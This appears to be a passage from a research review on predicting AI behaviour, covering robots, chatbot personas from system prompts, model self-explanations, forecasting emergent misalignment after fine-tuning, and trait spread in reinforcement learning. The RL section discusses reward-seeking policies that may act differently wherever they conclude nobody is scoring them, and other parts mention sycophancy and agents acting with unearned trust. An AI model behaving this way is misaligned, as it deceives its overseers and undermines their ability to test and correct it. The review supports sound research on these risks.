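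Some apparent failures on easy questions are due to faults in the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected a set of popular tests and found that, on many of the tests, wrong labels and badly written questions had caused most of the recorded mistakes. But nearly every model still made some real mistakes on nearly every corrected test. Faulty labels are also unlikely to explain wrong answers to addition problems, since a computer can calculate the correct sum.

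### Success rates for household robots

Robots raise the same problem in a more expensive form, because a robot that fails at a new task may break something. Sheidlower and colleagues' online experiment, in which extra information made people feel better informed, also shows whether it helped them predict. It covered robot foundation models, which are general-purpose policies that can attempt many tasks on request. After excluding 11 people, the researchers had 101 participants. Each participant considered 16 household tasks and saw a different combination of four types of information for each:

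- the robot's estimated success rate on the requested task
- a likely way for it to fail at that task
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a way it had failed at that similar task

The figures, including those presented as estimates, came from published robot trials. After answering questions about each task, participants watched a randomly chosen video of the robot succeeding or failing, and the chance of seeing a success matched the robot's real success rate.

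Most participants considered all four types useful: 84% for the similar task's success rate, 79% for the requested task's success rate, 71% for failures at the similar task and 63% for failures at the requested task. But only the success rate on the requested task significantly improved their predictions, and people were right just 61.9% of the time with it. (The researchers didn't ask for a prediction directly. They counted people who agreed that they were confident of success as predicting success, and everyone else, including the undecided, as predicting failure.)

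The published success rates for the 16 tasks make it possible to calculate how well some simple rules would do on average.

| Rule | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict success | 66% |
| Predict success if the requested task's rate is above 50% | 76% |
| Predict success if the similar task's rate is above 50% | 49% |

Participants with the most helpful information did worse than someone who always predicted success would have, although counting undecided answers as predictions of failure may have lowered their score. The type of information that more people called useful than any other would have been no better than a coin toss for predicting the outcome. The success rates of the requested and similar tasks differed by 30 percentage points on average. For example, the robot put a can of soup in the refrigerator 80% of the time, but a bottle of tea in the refrigerator door only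 20%.

Three members of the researchers' laboratory had chosen the similar tasks by judging which ones needed the same skills. Some pairs combined results from different robots and models, and many rates came from only five attempts, so a single robot's results might carry over better. Nineteen participants mentioned that the value of past results depended on how similar the tasks were, but they probably had no way of knowing that a bottle would be so much harder than a can.

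Descriptions of failures may be useful even when they don't improve this measure of accuracy. Someone who knows that a robot tends to drop things can stand ready to catch a vase, even if she can't say whether it will drop this one. In the in-person study, 14 people watched a robot arm repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf in a university building. Most again considered every type of information useful, and some worried about damage, such as a can falling on a tiled floor. They didn't predict what the robot would do, so this part of the study can't show whether the information they wanted would help them predict.

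### When ability carries over

The assumption that ability carries over between tasks is reasonable for some purposes. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test of reasoning, found a correlation of 0.89 between models' accuracy on its easy and hard problems. Someone choosing between two models can expect the one that does better on easy problems to do better on hard ones too. But this correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't help someone who has already chosen a model predict which of its answers will be wrong.

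Carry-over may also improve as models become more capable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) predicted models' decisions from their probability estimates. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed highly accurate when the wording of the instructions, the subject or both were new. They were much less accurate for weaker models. These were statistical predictions based on many answers, so people who have seen only a few may not do as well.

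A model that answers a question correctly can fail on a slightly different version of it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also takes close variants of each prompt into account. On instructions about the number of words in the answer, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the stricter one, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83.1% and 40%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and found that adding a red herring lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell most on problems the models rated as easy, where a user might see little need to check the answer.

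People aren't entirely consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in problems about everyday cause and effect, and both people and language models did well on some versions and badly on others that seemed to need the same knowledge. But people have more experience with one another's mistakes than with those of models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use language models in place of human participants that seeing a model answer as people do on one task can lead them to expect the same on related tasks. It cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared models' predictions with people's in new situations.

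Judging by Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment, people seem to rely on a single idea of how clever someone is more for AI than for other people. That probably can't capture such uneven abilities, but a more detailed profile can do better. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe, a method that scores each task by how much it demands of 18 abilities and related features, such as attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. ADeLe uses a model's results on many scored tasks to build a profile of its strengths and weaknesses, and can then accurately predict whether the model will succeed at a task it has never attempted. A user who has seen only a handful of answers can't build such a profile, though a developer can by running enough tests.

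## Predicting language models from prompts, self-explanations and training data

A language model is a policy whose state is the text it has received and whose action is its reply. Let $\theta$ stand for the numbers that training has set inside the network, $p$ for the standing instructions that someone has written for it, and $x$ for the latest message. The reply is then

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid p, x)$$

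The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its reply at random according to the probabilities it assigns to possible replies, so the same message can produce different answers. People who want to predict $y$ without running many tests can read the instructions, ask the model to explain an earlier reply, or, if the policy hasn't been trained yet, examine the data that will determine $\theta$.

### Guessing a chatbot's character from its instructions

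Many services now let ordinary users write their own system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people in the United States to write one for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to the chatbot, participants predicted where it would fall on eight scales from 0 to 10. One scale ran from sycophantic (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) to honest.

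The researchers compared these predictions with measurements of activity inside the model, a small one called Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they had the model answer 40 questions under five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment. They averaged the network's internal activity over the replies of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers $\mathbf{b}$, called a persona vector. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the network's activity at the end of a participant's system prompt, the prompt's score for the trait is

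$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

A high empathy score means the activity resembles what the researchers recorded during compassionate replies. They rescaled the scores so that 1 was the highest they could get from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible.

The participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. (Each end of a scale counted as a trait, and one trait couldn't be analysed because it never appeared.) But the average prediction was significantly wrong for 11 of the 15. People expected their chatbots to score higher than they did on empathy, encouragement, truthfulness and honesty, and lower on sycophancy. The largest error was for seriousness, a neutral trait, on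 which the chatbots scored much higher than people expected.

The correlations are better evidence than the errors. Suppose a participant rates her chatbot 8 out of 10 for honesty, which the researchers convert to 0.6. She doesn't know what a score of 1 means on their scale, so she may appear to overestimate the chatbot's honesty even if she knows exactly how it will talk. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting such coarse ratings may have made people's predictions look too extreme. Overestimating honesty and underestimating sycophancy both come from the same rating, so they aren't separate findings.

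The scores also came from the prompt alone, before any conversation. When the researchers tested the scores on prompts written to express each trait at five levels, the level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (making things up). The study therefore suggests that people are too optimistic about their chatbots, but it doesn't show how often the chatbots flattered anyone.

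After making their predictions, 42 of the participants saw their prompt's scores in a circular diagram. Nobody predicted the traits again afterwards, so the study didn't test whether the diagram would have improved those predictions. The diagram made no significant difference to how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour, or to how often they revised their prompts, but those who saw it rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 on average. They also trusted their chatbots more than the other participants did (5.60 versus 5.13), but trust had changed by similar amounts in both groups, so part of this gap may have existed before anyone saw the diagram.

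One participant explicitly asked the chatbot for honesty, saw from the diagram that it wasn't giving honesty priority, and then received false information from it.

A prompt leaves even more unspecified when the model can take actions. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*) watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, two commercial agents that can browse the web and control a computer. Each participant attempted two of three tasks, which were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most used chatbots often, but none had experience with such agents.

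Participants generally completed the simple tasks the researchers had chosen, but the agents' abilities often didn't match what participants expected. Some of those expectations may come from advertising, and the researchers also reviewed how companies marketed 102 such products. Participants also struggled with the number of messages from the agents, and with agents that acted as if they had the user's trust before earning it. Interviewers asked people what they thought would happen next but didn't score their answers, so the study documents mismatches without measuring how accurately people predict agents. A wrong prediction can do more harm here than with a chatbot, because an agent may already have taken a step that the user can't reverse.

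### Asking the model for its reasons

A user can also ask a model why it gave an answer and use the reason to predict its other answers. This is counterfactual simulation using the model's own explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) called the accuracy of these predictions counterfactual simulatability.

It works only if the explanation bears on the new question. In an example from that paper, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that questions like this mostly test the reader's knowledge of the world.

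They took their questions from real records instead. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A predictor then says what the model will decide about another patient from the same records, who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised simulatability gain is

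$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

This is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and moral dilemmas. The explanations raised accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but the researchers found no clear trend among the leading commercial models.

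The predictors were five language models, not people. Hong and Roth's human participants gained two percentage points from GPT-4's explanations, a normalised gain of only about 5%. The comparison is rough because the questions and models were different, but it gives no reason to expect people to benefit as much from an explanation as a language model does.

Some explanations also mislead predictors, which the average doesn't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened between 5% and 15% of the time. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the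 stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with a normalised gain of 6%, and most useful for diagnosing diabetes, with 43%. A user therefore can't assume that explanations that helped her predict a model's medical answers will also help her predict its ethical ones.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that a model's account of its reasons is unlikely to come from genuine introspection and that tests of such accounts often ignore randomness in the model's answers. If a model answers the same question differently each time, even a perfect explanation can't make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect by having two of their models answer every question many times. Always predicting the most likely answer would have given a normalised gain of 78% for one model and 91%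 for the other. The actual gain was about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

*From Plausible to Actionable* also points out that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. The request changes $x$, so someone who studies a model's explained answers may see slightly different behaviour than she would if she didn't ask for explanations.

### How much of an explanation is about the model?

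An explanation might help because it contains sensible reasoning about the question, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. Predictions were still better with the model's own explanation for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so another model could have supplied most of what made the explanations useful.

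*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which score parts of the input by their influence, much as LIME does. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and had to predict that model's answer to the other. The researchers used a fixed template to put the attributions into words, for example by stating that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

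| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

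When a chatbot was asked to explain an answer it had already given, its explanation helped much less in predicting its behavior than a quotation of the most influential sentence did. Most of the benefit of these attributions disappeared when another language model rewrote them in better prose.

Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning makes its answers much easier to predict, partly because the reasoning contains information about the passage. In one example, GPT-5-mini had to predict a model's answer about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which makes it nearly obvious that the question has no answer. Llama-3's reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini used it to predict the other two models, about three-quarters of the 24.0 points it added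 for Llama-3 itself. The reasoning is still useful to someone who needs a prediction, but these gains don't show that it reveals much about how that particular model works.

### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave in many situations that the data never covered. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad business advice could also misbehave on unrelated topics, which people might not expect from looking at the training data.

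In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe such misbehaviour as unexpected and say that reading the data is often not enough to tell whether it will appear. They tested how well AI forecasters could predict it, using more than 5,000 questions. Each question is about one model, one fine-tuning dataset and one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, and the forecaster estimates the probability that the training will make that misbehaviour more common.

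To find the true answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets. Some datasets contained harmful advice on one subject, written to evade automatic filters. Others contained harmless questions and answers, or ordinary training data with some bad examples mixed in. The researchers measured each misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and only one of the four replies eagerly agrees. The researchers counted a misbehaviour as having emerged if the model chose such replies significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless training would cause.

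The test questions used the five strongest models and datasets that the forecasters had not trained on. The misbehaviour emerged in about 22% of cases. In the table, AUC measures how well a forecaster distinguished these cases from the rest, and guessing would score 0.5. The first row is calculated for a forecaster who knows only the overall rate.

| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
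| Always says 22% | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| The model that will be fine-tuned | 0.448 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 leading models | 0.653 | |
| Open model trained on earlier results | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four measurements | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Formula combining the same four measurements | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Leading models that simply read a description and 100 training examples did little better than guessing, and some did worse. The most successful method had one AI system investigate the dataset and report on it, and then fed four numbers into a formula:

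$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3 B + w_4 b)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often the misbehaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, $\gamma$ is how coherently the data pushes the model towards it, $B$ is the strongest such push towards any of the 16 misbehaviours, and $b$ is how often the model already chose the bad reply. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ to results from weaker models. Given the same numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's.

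The formula relied almost entirely on $B$. To predict whether a set of bad business advice will make a model deceptive, it is apparently more useful to know how strongly the advice pushes the model towards bad behaviour of any kind than whether the advice itself is deceptive. A developer who checks a dataset only for the behaviour she is worried about could easily miss the risk.

The models forecast themselves poorly, whereas models' own explanations had a small advantage in Mayne and colleagues' study. A model may be able to describe its present decisions slightly better than another model can, yet be unable to predict how training will change it. But the models that forecast themselves were also weaker than the other forecasters, so they may just have been worse at forecasting.

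All these forecasters were AI systems, so the results don't show how well human experts would do. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models matched or beat people at similar forecasts. If that holds here, experts who only read the data would also do poorly. But an experienced researcher might know things about fine-tuning that the models don't.

The forecasts also cover a limited kind of training and behaviour. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and the models were tested on choosing replies from a list, which differs from producing them in conversation. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models trained on the rest did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear. Every question also specified which of 16 problems to look for, which made the task easier than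 that of a developer trying to anticipate a problem nobody has thought of.

### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

People can read the examples used for fine-tuning before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so its developers can't read in advance everything it will learn from. Forecasts of such training are also less reliable. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the progress of training runs. The best scored 0.63 to 0.65 for skill on fine-tuning runs, compared with 0.55 for a method that extrapolates curves. On reinforcement learning, the commercial models' scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.43. These forecasts cover only how training progresses, so even a perfect one wouldn't show which habits the model picks up.

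In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical basis for predicting those habits. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They hope these measurements will let researchers test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about misaligned traits.

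*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is after one round of training is

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is 1 for replies with the trait and 0 for others, $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies a reply's probability, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$. The covariance is positive if replies with the trait tend to gain probability.

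Suppose half of a model's replies contain flattery and training rewards only correct answers. By coincidence, 60% of the flattering replies are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If training multiplies the probability of each correct reply by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8, the total probability of flattering replies rises by 4%, from 50% to 52%, even though training doesn't reward flattery itself.

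*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first demonstrated with a small artificial policy that a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was correlated with what the reward measured, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in no reply couldn't spread. This also fits the agent that learned to run to the end of CoinRun levels. In training, running right and reaching the coin always occurred together, so the reward favoured both.

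The equation is most useful to developers who already suspect a trait, because they have to measure it in the model's replies. It also describes only one round at a time. Flattery keeps spreading only while flattering replies are more often correct, and that may change as the model learns.

Varying the training tasks, for instance by moving the coin, can break such coincidences. But van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including working out what earns reward and doing it. *Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. A reward-seeking policy could be especially hard to predict from tests, since it might behave differently wherever it concludes that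 nobody is scoring it.

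## Teaching with chosen demonstrations

Nobody can watch an agent in every state it might meet, so a developer who wants other people to understand a policy has to choose a few runs to show them. A policy summary is a small set of demonstrations chosen to convey how an agent behaves in general. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare it to the videos that scouting agencies make of athletes, except that a summary should include failures as well as successes. They define it as a set of $k$ clips, each covering $l$ consecutive states and the agent's actions in them, where $k$ is limited by the viewer's time.

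Algorithms choose these clips in two main ways. Some pick clips of states where the agent's choice of action matters most. Others model what a viewer would infer from each clip and pick the ones that would most improve her beliefs about the policy.

### States where the choice matters

Amir and Amir's algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, measures the importance of a state from the agent's own estimates of future reward, $Q(s,a)$:

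$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one instead. They call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. The two rules can rank states differently, as these invented values for a game like Ms. Pacman show:

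| State | Up | Down | Left | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts nearby | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| Ghost close on one side | 100 | 98 | 98 | 0 | **100** | 26 |
| Only one way to escape | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | **52.5** |

Neither rule selects the quiet state. HIGHLIGHTS gives the highest score to the state with a ghost on one side, although three of the four moves there are fine. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because one terrible action that the agent would never take can make a state look important.

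In experiments, HIGHLIGHTS ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pacman and kept the five most important clips, each 40 steps long. Because all five could show nearly the same narrow escape, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

Participants watched summaries of two of three agents and chose which one should play on their behalf. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, with 40 people, HIGHLIGHTS led to better choices than random clips or clips from the start of a game. The opening clips particularly misled people comparing the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped most with the hardest comparison,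 between the two weaker agents.

People's confidence didn't reliably reflect these gains. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may consider a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

Choosing the better player is also a different task from predicting what it will do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that importance measures tend to select extreme behaviour, in states where the agent risks doing very badly. A viewer may therefore learn little about what the agent does the rest of the time. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents with very different overall ability can act alike in important states and so have similar summaries. It proposes choosing clips of states where the agents would act differently.

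A poorly trained agent may also estimate $Q$ poorly and so fail to mark states that people would consider important. Huang and colleagues try to use this weakness. If a self-driving car's critical states include pedestrians at a crosswalk but not pedestrians crossing elsewhere, a passenger who notices the omission knows when to be ready to take over.

They tested critical states on 60 online workers, using two policies for driving on a simulated highway. The policies crashed about equally often, but the one with less training failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. For each policy, participants saw either ten critical states, its behaviour in random states, or a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the people who saw critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from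 the less-trained policy.

These people were also more willing than the others to leave either policy in control, which could be dangerous if a policy looks sensible in its critical states but fails elsewhere. People may also not notice what a summary omits. In another experiment, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong, most of them from small sets of critical states that the researchers assembled by hand. A wrong action in the set significantly lowered people's trust, but a missing critical state did not.

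### Choosing clips for a particular learner

The alternative is to treat the viewer as a learner who has several candidate policies in mind. If $P(\theta)$ is her belief in candidate $\theta$ and $P(\xi\mid\theta)$ is how likely that candidate would be to produce demonstration $\xi$, then Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

$$P(\theta\mid\xi)=\frac{P(\xi\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\xi\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

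The algorithm looks for demonstrations that would lead her to assign the highest probability to the true policy.

Suppose a viewer of the four-room grid thinks the agent either goes to the marker, goes to the bottom-right corner, or follows a memorised route and moves at random when off that route. She gives each possibility a probability of one third. The agent actually goes to the corner. The table shows what she should believe after a single demonstration, assuming that agents heading for the same square take the same route.

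| Demonstration | Goes to marker | Goes to corner | Memorised route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Starts top-left, marker in the corner (as in training) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Starts top-left, marker moved | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Starts top-right, marker in the corner | about 1/2 | about 1/2 | almost 0 |
| Starts top-right, marker moved | 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

All three policies produce the training run with probability 1, so watching it doesn't help an observer tell them apart. When the start and the marker both change, the policies behave differently, and one demonstration is enough to show which policy the agent has. An agent that goes to the marker would never walk to the empty corner, and an agent moving at random would have only about a one-in-a-million chance ($0.25^{10}$) of matching ten moves of the direct route.

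Even a clever algorithm for choosing demonstrations can't help if it has only training runs to choose from, because none of them distinguishes the candidate policies. Importance measures have the same limit. In Frost and colleagues' study, critical states from the training room did little to prepare participants for a different room. The summary has to include runs of the policy in conditions where the candidates would behave differently.

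The method also assumes that the viewer has considered the true policy. If she had never considered that the agent might go to the corner, the last demonstration in the table would rule out the marker and leave her with the memorised route, even if it fits badly. A real person might then think of a new explanation, but the formula doesn't allow for that.

### Teaching people how a car drives

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tested the learner model with a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward was a weighted sum of five features, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and how much it turned. Each candidate $\theta$ was a set of weights. The car's true weights made it fairly willing to drive close to other cars, and it always took the best path for those weights.

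The algorithm could choose from 21,216 situations on a three-lane highway with one other car. Most revealed little about the weights, because the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other car. A situation was more informative if the car had to move into an occupied lane, where it could either speed up and cut in ahead of the other car or brake and merge behind it.

To choose examples, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people make inferences. The simplest is exact inference, in which the viewer rejects every candidate whose best path differs at all from the one she saw. One example is then enough, since every candidate would have driven at least slightly differently. But people can't see such small differences, so the researchers also tried models of approximate inference, based on the distance $d$ between the observed path and a candidate's best path:

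$$P(\xi\mid\theta)\propto\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{if } d>\tau\end{cases}\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\xi\mid\theta)\propto e^{-\lambda d}$$

With the formula on the left, the viewer keeps every candidate whose distance $d$ is within a cut-off $\tau$ and rejects the rest. With the formula on the right, candidates gradually become less likely as $d$ grows, at a rate set by $\lambda$. The researchers measured $d$ as the difference in reward, as the average physical distance between the paths, or by whether the two paths followed the same strategy, such as merging behind. The choice of formula makes no difference when $d$ compares strategies, so there were five approximate models.

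After exclusions, 161 online workers watched examples chosen with one of the six models. They then picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style in each of six new traffic situations and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was their confidence rating, made negative if they were wrong.

People did best with examples chosen by an approximate model that used physical distance and a cut-off. They scored significantly higher than people whose example came from the exact model (p = 0.025), but this p-value overstates the evidence because the researchers picked the best of five models and then tested it on the same answers. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Across the groups, the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

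Situations chosen with the best model didn't work significantly better than eight chosen at random (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues looked into why and found that people who had seen one strategy but not its alternative did worse on the alternative than people who had seen neither. For example, people who watched the car cut in front of another tended to think it would always cut in.

The researchers therefore changed the algorithm to add examples until it had covered all eight strategies, two for each of four kinds of situation. The best model then did significantly better than random situations (p = 0.049), while random examples that covered all the strategies did not (p = 0.159). The first result would probably not remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Still, it makes sense that coverage would matter. According to *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate* (2024),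 recent work suggests that people focus on the overall pattern of a robot's behaviour, such as merging, and make only coarse predictions that fit it.

The test situations were new to the participants, but the car pursued the same objective perfectly in all of them, which a trained network may not do.

### Inferring a goal or copying a similar case

People may remember the most similar situation they have seen and expect the same action, rather than think about the agent's goal. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) made a summary for each way of thinking and asked 147 people to predict nine actions in states that the summary didn't include. One agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and the other chose drugs for simulated HIV patients, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised.

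| Task | Guessing | Summary for copying | Summary for inferring goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 25% | 45% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | 20% | 38% | 37% |

In the drug task, 78% of participants described copying similar cases, and only one described working out what a treatment was for. The summary designed for copying worked significantly better. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference there, but people who said they had inferred a goal got 66% of actions right, compared with 27% for those who said they had copied.

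These groups are small, and the people who inferred goals may have been better at the task. But in new conditions, there may be no similar case to copy. A correctly inferred goal can still help there, as long as the agent keeps pursuing it.

An algorithm that chooses demonstrations in advance has no information about how a particular viewer reasons, although quizzing the viewer along the way could provide some. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead estimates what a person with certain beliefs would expect the robot to do, and selects demonstrations by how much they would teach that person given those expectations. It also introduces the task's features gradually, starting with demonstrations that involve only some of them.

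### Varying one thing at a time

Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (2022), draw on research in education instead. The Variation Theory of Learning holds that people discover which features of a concept matter by seeing one feature vary while the others stay fixed. It recommends four steps, which might look like this for an agent in the grid that goes to the corner:

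1. **Repetition:** the viewer watches the agent several times with the same start and the same marker.
2. **Contrast:** she watches it next to an agent that goes to the marker, in the same grid and from the same start, so that only the policy differs.
3. **Generalization:** she watches the original agent from other starts and with the marker in other places.
4. **Fusion:** everything varies at once, as it would in ordinary use.

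In *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022), Booth says that researchers very rarely show people negative examples, which can teach them what a robot is not. But in the grid, contrast helps only if the marker has moved, because the two agents look identical when it is in the corner.

In *Varying How We Teach* (2023), Horter, Glassman and colleagues used a robot arm to test contrast. The arm moved unnaturally, turning its wrist before its other joints. For each of six movements, participants chose which of three videos showed how the arm would get from one position to another. One wrong video showed a natural movement, and the other showed the arm turning its shoulder first.

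One group of participants had no training. A second group watched 14 videos of the correct motion, each to a different target. A third group saw only seven targets, but for each one they watched the correct motion next to the shoulder-first one, with labels showing which was correct.

| Training | All movements | Familiar positions | New start or end position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | | |
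| Correct motion only | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Correct and incorrect motions | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

Without training, people chose the natural movement about 90% of the time, much as people expected the grid agent to succeed again in a new room. The overall gain from contrast was not significant (p = 0.08), but the gain on new positions was (p = 0.01). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which assume that contrast could only help, and would be about twice as large in the more usual two-sided tests. The test for new positions also seems to have counted each person twice, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

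Someone who has learned only that the arm doesn't move naturally can rule out one of the three videos and guess between the other two, which explains the 50% score. People in the contrast group had seen the shoulder-first motion labelled as wrong, and it was one of the wrong answers in the test. Their higher score suggests that contrast taught them to tell that motion from the correct one, but it doesn't show that they could have recognised a wrong motion they had never seen.

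Horter, Booth and Gadiraju (2024), in *Helping People Predict Agent Behaviors by Operationalizing the Variation Theory of Learning*, extended this work to simulated highway driving. They found evidence in two domains that variation theory can help people identify an agent's behaviour in new settings.

It is less clear which step helps most. *Getting In Your Robot's Head*, a thesis summary, describes a test of the first three steps with self-driving cars. In situations people had not seen in training, the generalization step improved accuracy by 9% over watching repeated examples. The contrast step, which had looked promising with the robot arm, produced the lowest accuracy overall but the highest trust in the car. Combining the steps helped mainly in situations like those in training.

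### Recognising behaviour and predicting it

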